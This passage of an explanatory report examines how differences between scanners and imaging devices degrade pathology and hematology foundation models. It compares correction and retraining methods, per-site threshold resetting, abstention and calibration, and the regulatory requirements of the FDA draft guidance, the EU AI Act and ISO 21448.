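If this were exactly right, subtracting each scanner's average from its encodings would remove b and leave the differences between tissues intact.

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested how much of the difference between scanners can be removed by correcting for each scanner's average shift in the encodings. They used 480 regions of tissue, each scanned on five machines, and measured the distance between encodings of the same region. The correction reduced this distance by 39 per cent for one encoder and 21 per cent for another. For a scanner absent from the fitting data, they could subtract only the average shift of the other scanners, which reduced the distance by 15 and 10 per cent. A consistent offset therefore accounts for part of the distance between scans, but most of the distance remains after correction.

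One method estimates the correction for each slide from its other regions. It reduced the distance by 16 to 39 per cent. Most of that gain remained when the researchers used regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner, so the slide's own regions contributed only 6 to 9 per cent of the gain. The researchers did not test whether the method improved any diagnosis, and they warn that the directions they attribute to the scanner may also contain biology.

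Another method removes whole directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 along which the scanners' averages differ most, the corrected encoding is

z′ = z − UUᵀz

In two dimensions, if the scanners differ only from left to right, this flattens every point onto a vertical line. Any real left-to-right difference between tissues disappears too.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained linear classifiers on encodings of white blood cell images from one collection and tested them on three other collections made with different equipment. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each cell type so that rare types count as much as common ones, was at least 0.98 on new images from the original collection and 34 to 72 per cent lower on the others.

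Removing the three directions that best separated the collections raised macro-F1 on the other collections by an average of 0.063 across 11 encoders, without lowering it on the original collection. The gain was 0.145 for the small version of DINOv2, 0.01 to 0.05 for DinoBloom, which was built for blood cells, and about zero for BiomedCLIP. The classifiers had therefore relied partly on the scanner, but most of the performance loss had other causes. Sharma and Tapadiva present the method as a diagnostic test, not for laboratory use.

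### How a correction can erase real signal

Subtracting a scanner's average works only if the scanner has recorded a typical mix of cases. Suppose one number in the encoding averages 1 for neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, and −1 for lymphocytes, and a classifier calls everything above 0 a neutrophil. A new scanner adds 0.5 to this number for every cell. If a batch contains equal numbers of both types, the batch average is 0.5, and subtracting that restores the original values.

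If 80 per cent of the batch are neutrophils, the average is

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 1.1

Subtracting 1.1 moves the neutrophils to 0.4 and the lymphocytes to −1.6. This removes the 0.5 added by the scanner, but also 0.6 that came from the cells themselves, so many neutrophils now fall on the wrong side of the line.

Sharma and Tapadiva found that standardising each batch helped when the cell types were balanced, but lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 with mixes like those in real blood. Their alternative first predicts each cell's type, averages each type separately and then takes the mean of those averages. It raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average and helped in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix, although it made 29 of 270 results for individual encoders worse. It needs at least 32 cells at a time, and the initial predictions must be mostly correct.

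Pritha and colleagues found a similar loss in microscope images of lymph nodes from four hospitals. After they standardised each hospital's encodings, a linear classifier could no longer identify the hospital, but tumour detection at hospitals outside the training data also got worse. For the encoder Phikon, the AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.929. On the liver scans, a classifier could still identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.999 after correction with ComBat, a common method that adjusts the average and spread of each measurement. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) also reports that differences between sites remained in brain-scan encodings after ComBat.

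### Retraining on paired scans

Paired scans can also teach a network which differences to ignore. ScanGen, the method that Carloni and colleagues developed for lung cancer slides, adds a small network after the encoder and trains it to minimise

(1 − α) d(a, a′)² + α max(0, r − d(a, b))²

Here d is the distance between two encodings, a and a′ are scans of the same specimen from two scanners, and b is a scan of a different specimen from the same scanner as a. The first term pulls the encodings of a and a′ together. The second pushes the encodings of a and b apart until the distance between them reaches r. Without the second term, the network could minimize the loss by giving every slide the same encoding.

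Carloni and colleagues trained the added network on scans of 54 specimens and tested it on 224 others. They measured variation between scanners by dividing the standard deviation of each specimen's outputs by their average size.

| Encoder | Variation without ScanGen | Variation with ScanGen | AUC without | AUC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 38.9% | 12.1% | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Virchow | 44.3% | 20.6% | 0.744 | 0.758 |
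| H-Optimus-0 | 32.4% | 21.5% | 0.821 | 0.835 |
| UNI | 40.1% | 31.8% | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| GigaPath | 45.0% | 41.4% | 0.736 | 0.770 |

The mutation test became slightly more accurate for every encoder, but GigaPath's outputs hardly became more consistent, and the researchers do not explain why. Training on three scanner types reduced the variation across all six by 27 per cent, and the gains levelled off at five. The choice of scanners also mattered, as the worst-performing combinations most often included two similar Leica models.

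A network trained this way serves only one diagnosis. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, adjusts the encoder itself, so that every later task can benefit. It trains on images of 46 kinds of tissue, stained in ten ways and scanned on five machines. Each training step uses two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 places in the tissue. For each place, the encoder has to match the image from one combination to the image of the same place among the 900 from the other. Those 900 images all share the same stain and scanner, so recognising either doesn't help the encoder find the match.

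SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven encoders tested, including Phikon-v2, which rose from 0.470 to 0.836. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. In a more independent test, on 38 tasks from another collection of cancer slides, average AUC rose by between 0.009 and 0.038.

The losses were on slides from TCGA, an American archive in which a slide's source often reveals its type of cancer. On one set of TCGA tasks, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The encoders may have stopped using the source as a shortcut, in which case the lower scores better reflect their ability, or they may have lost real information about the tissue. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. On PathoROB's TCGA images, where the hospital does not indicate the type of cancer, the encoders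 also grouped tissue types slightly less well, which suggests that they lost at least some biological information. Confidence scores also became less accurate for four of the seven encoders.

Filiot and colleagues retrained ten encoders. Robustness rose for all ten, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87, as did their average score on 63 slide-level tasks. The paper reports no trade-off, but two of the encoders got slightly worse on one of the other benchmarks. It also doesn't describe the training method, so other laboratories can't check or repeat it. Correcting the output falls short because, in the original H-Optimus-0, the ability to match the same tissue across scanners developed only in the last few layers. After retraining, the encoder reached the same level about eight layers earlier.

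### A new recording instead of a larger model

None of these methods can restore what the sensor or the file has removed. The data processing inequality rules this out for both a larger model and an ensemble (a group of models that vote), because they compute their answers from the same file. Ten models that receive the photo with the white sky may all answer "cloudy", but their agreement contains no information about the sky. An ensemble can still help with obscured information, because averaging cancels some of the models' separate mistakes.

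Keeping the original data is the cheapest protection. A raw 12-megapixel photo with 12 bits per pixel takes up 18 megabytes, several times as much as a typical JPEG, but it lets a developer change the rounding, brightness window or compression later. Añez and colleagues could recover their mammography model's performance because they still had the original files.

When the sensor has lost information, only a recording that differs in the step that caused the loss can help. Adding a second camera of the same model beside the first doubles the light collected and improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 40 per cent, but the second camera clips the same bright sky. A shorter exposure avoids this clipping. Radar can detect a car through fog that hides it from cameras.

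### Resetting thresholds at each site

A new scanner can shift a model's scores without changing their order, so a threshold that worked at one hospital may fail at another. In the liver study, the neural network ranked patients better than chance on every new scanner. But at the standard threshold of 0.5, it was no more accurate than calling every patient free of cirrhosis.

| How the threshold was set | Scanner A | Scanner B1 | Scanner B2 |
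|---|---|---|---|
| Left at 0.5 | 61.8% | 39.1% | 47.9% |
| Chosen to flag the same share of patients as had cirrhosis in the training data | 54.1% | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Chosen using diagnoses from the new scanner | 64.3% | 73.9% | 71.2% |

The method in the middle row needs no diagnoses, but it assumes that cirrhosis is as common at the new site as it was in training. On B2, cirrhosis was about equally common in both, at about 52 per cent, and the method worked almost as well as using diagnoses. On scanner A, cirrhosis was much rarer than in the training data (38 per cent compared with about 59 per cent), so the method flagged too many patients and did worse than the old threshold.

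Using local diagnoses is more reliable, but a site needs enough of them. If a model detects a share p of n real cases, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90 per cent sensitivity and 100 cases, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 84 to 96 per cent. With 20 cases, it is nearly 7 points.

### Abstaining

A system can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person or ask for another recording. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10 per cent. This rule works only if the model's stated confidence is accurate, and a new device can make that confidence inaccurate too. Sharma and Tapadiva found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.004 on familiar blood-cell images and 0.35 on images from other equipment. A model that is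 95 per cent confident but right 60 per cent of the time would never refer a case under this rule.

The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one number T before turning them into probabilities. Fitting T on the original images reduced the gap only to 0.32, because the model was already well calibrated on those images, so T came out close to 1. Fitting T on labelled images from the new equipment reduced it to 0.07.

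Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, must also detect when evidence is missing. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, turned answerable questions into unanswerable ones by removing or damaging the evidence, then tested three leading models on 2,079 questions. With ordinary instructions, the models rarely abstained, and a simple rule based on their confidence did better. The models did abstain when the image or text was absent altogether, but when it was degraded or contradictory, they tried to interpret it and answered anyway. Most of the capture effects in the earlier sections are of this second kind, where the model receives an image that looks complete but has something missing.

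Groups of cooperating models abstained more often but got fewer of the answerable questions right. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need training in when to abstain, and that better instructions or more models will not be enough.

The format of the data can decide whether a model notices a gap. In *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026), models had to find the dip in a spectrum, a measurement of light at many wavelengths. The researchers then cut out the stretch that contained the dip, which made "undetermined" the right answer. Three systems never gave that answer in any format. A fourth, Luna at a low reasoning setting, gave it for all 16 tables in nanometres, 15 of 16 in micrometres and 10 of 16 in scientific notation, but for none of the tables in electronvolts and at most 3 of 16 plots.

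One possible reason is that a missing stretch stands out in a table with regular steps, such as 500, 510, 520 and then 580 nanometres. In electronvolts (about 1,240 divided by the wavelength in nanometres), the steps are uneven even when no data are missing. When models did answer, a common mistake was to choose the band with the most extreme value still visible. With only 16 spectra per format, small differences mean little, but the difference between 16 and 0 is too large to be chance.

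Ordinary software can do some of this job, because many capture problems are easy to measure. It can count clipped pixels in the area that matters, compare the frame rate with the length of the event, or check whether the recording comes from a device that the developer tested. If a check fails, the system can abstain even if the model is confident.

### What the rules ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it recommends what companies should include in applications to sell these devices, and how they should design, deploy and maintain them. Under the draft, companies should describe the data the device receives, list compatible input devices and acquisition protocols, and show that their test data represent the equipment and patients the device will be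 used with.

The guidance would not be binding even in its final form. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of documents it plans to publish as resources allow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that AI was among the agency's topics for the 2027 fiscal year, so the text was apparently still a draft.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Companies must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article does not mention sensors or file formats. Article 10, on training data, and Article 13, which requires instructions to specify the input data where appropriate, are more relevant to them.

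These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of them. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI inside products or their safety components, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's separate law on vehicle approval.

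The main reference for driving functions is ISO 21448, a voluntary standard published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards caused by an incomplete design or inadequate performance when no component has broken. For example, a camera facing low sun may work as its manufacturer intended and still miss a lorry. Developers following the standard are expected to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from them and search for dangerous situations they have not yet thought of. The standard sets no minimum bit depth, frame rate or resolution, and neither do the FDA draft or Article 15. Its revision, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was still a working draft on 3 July 2026.
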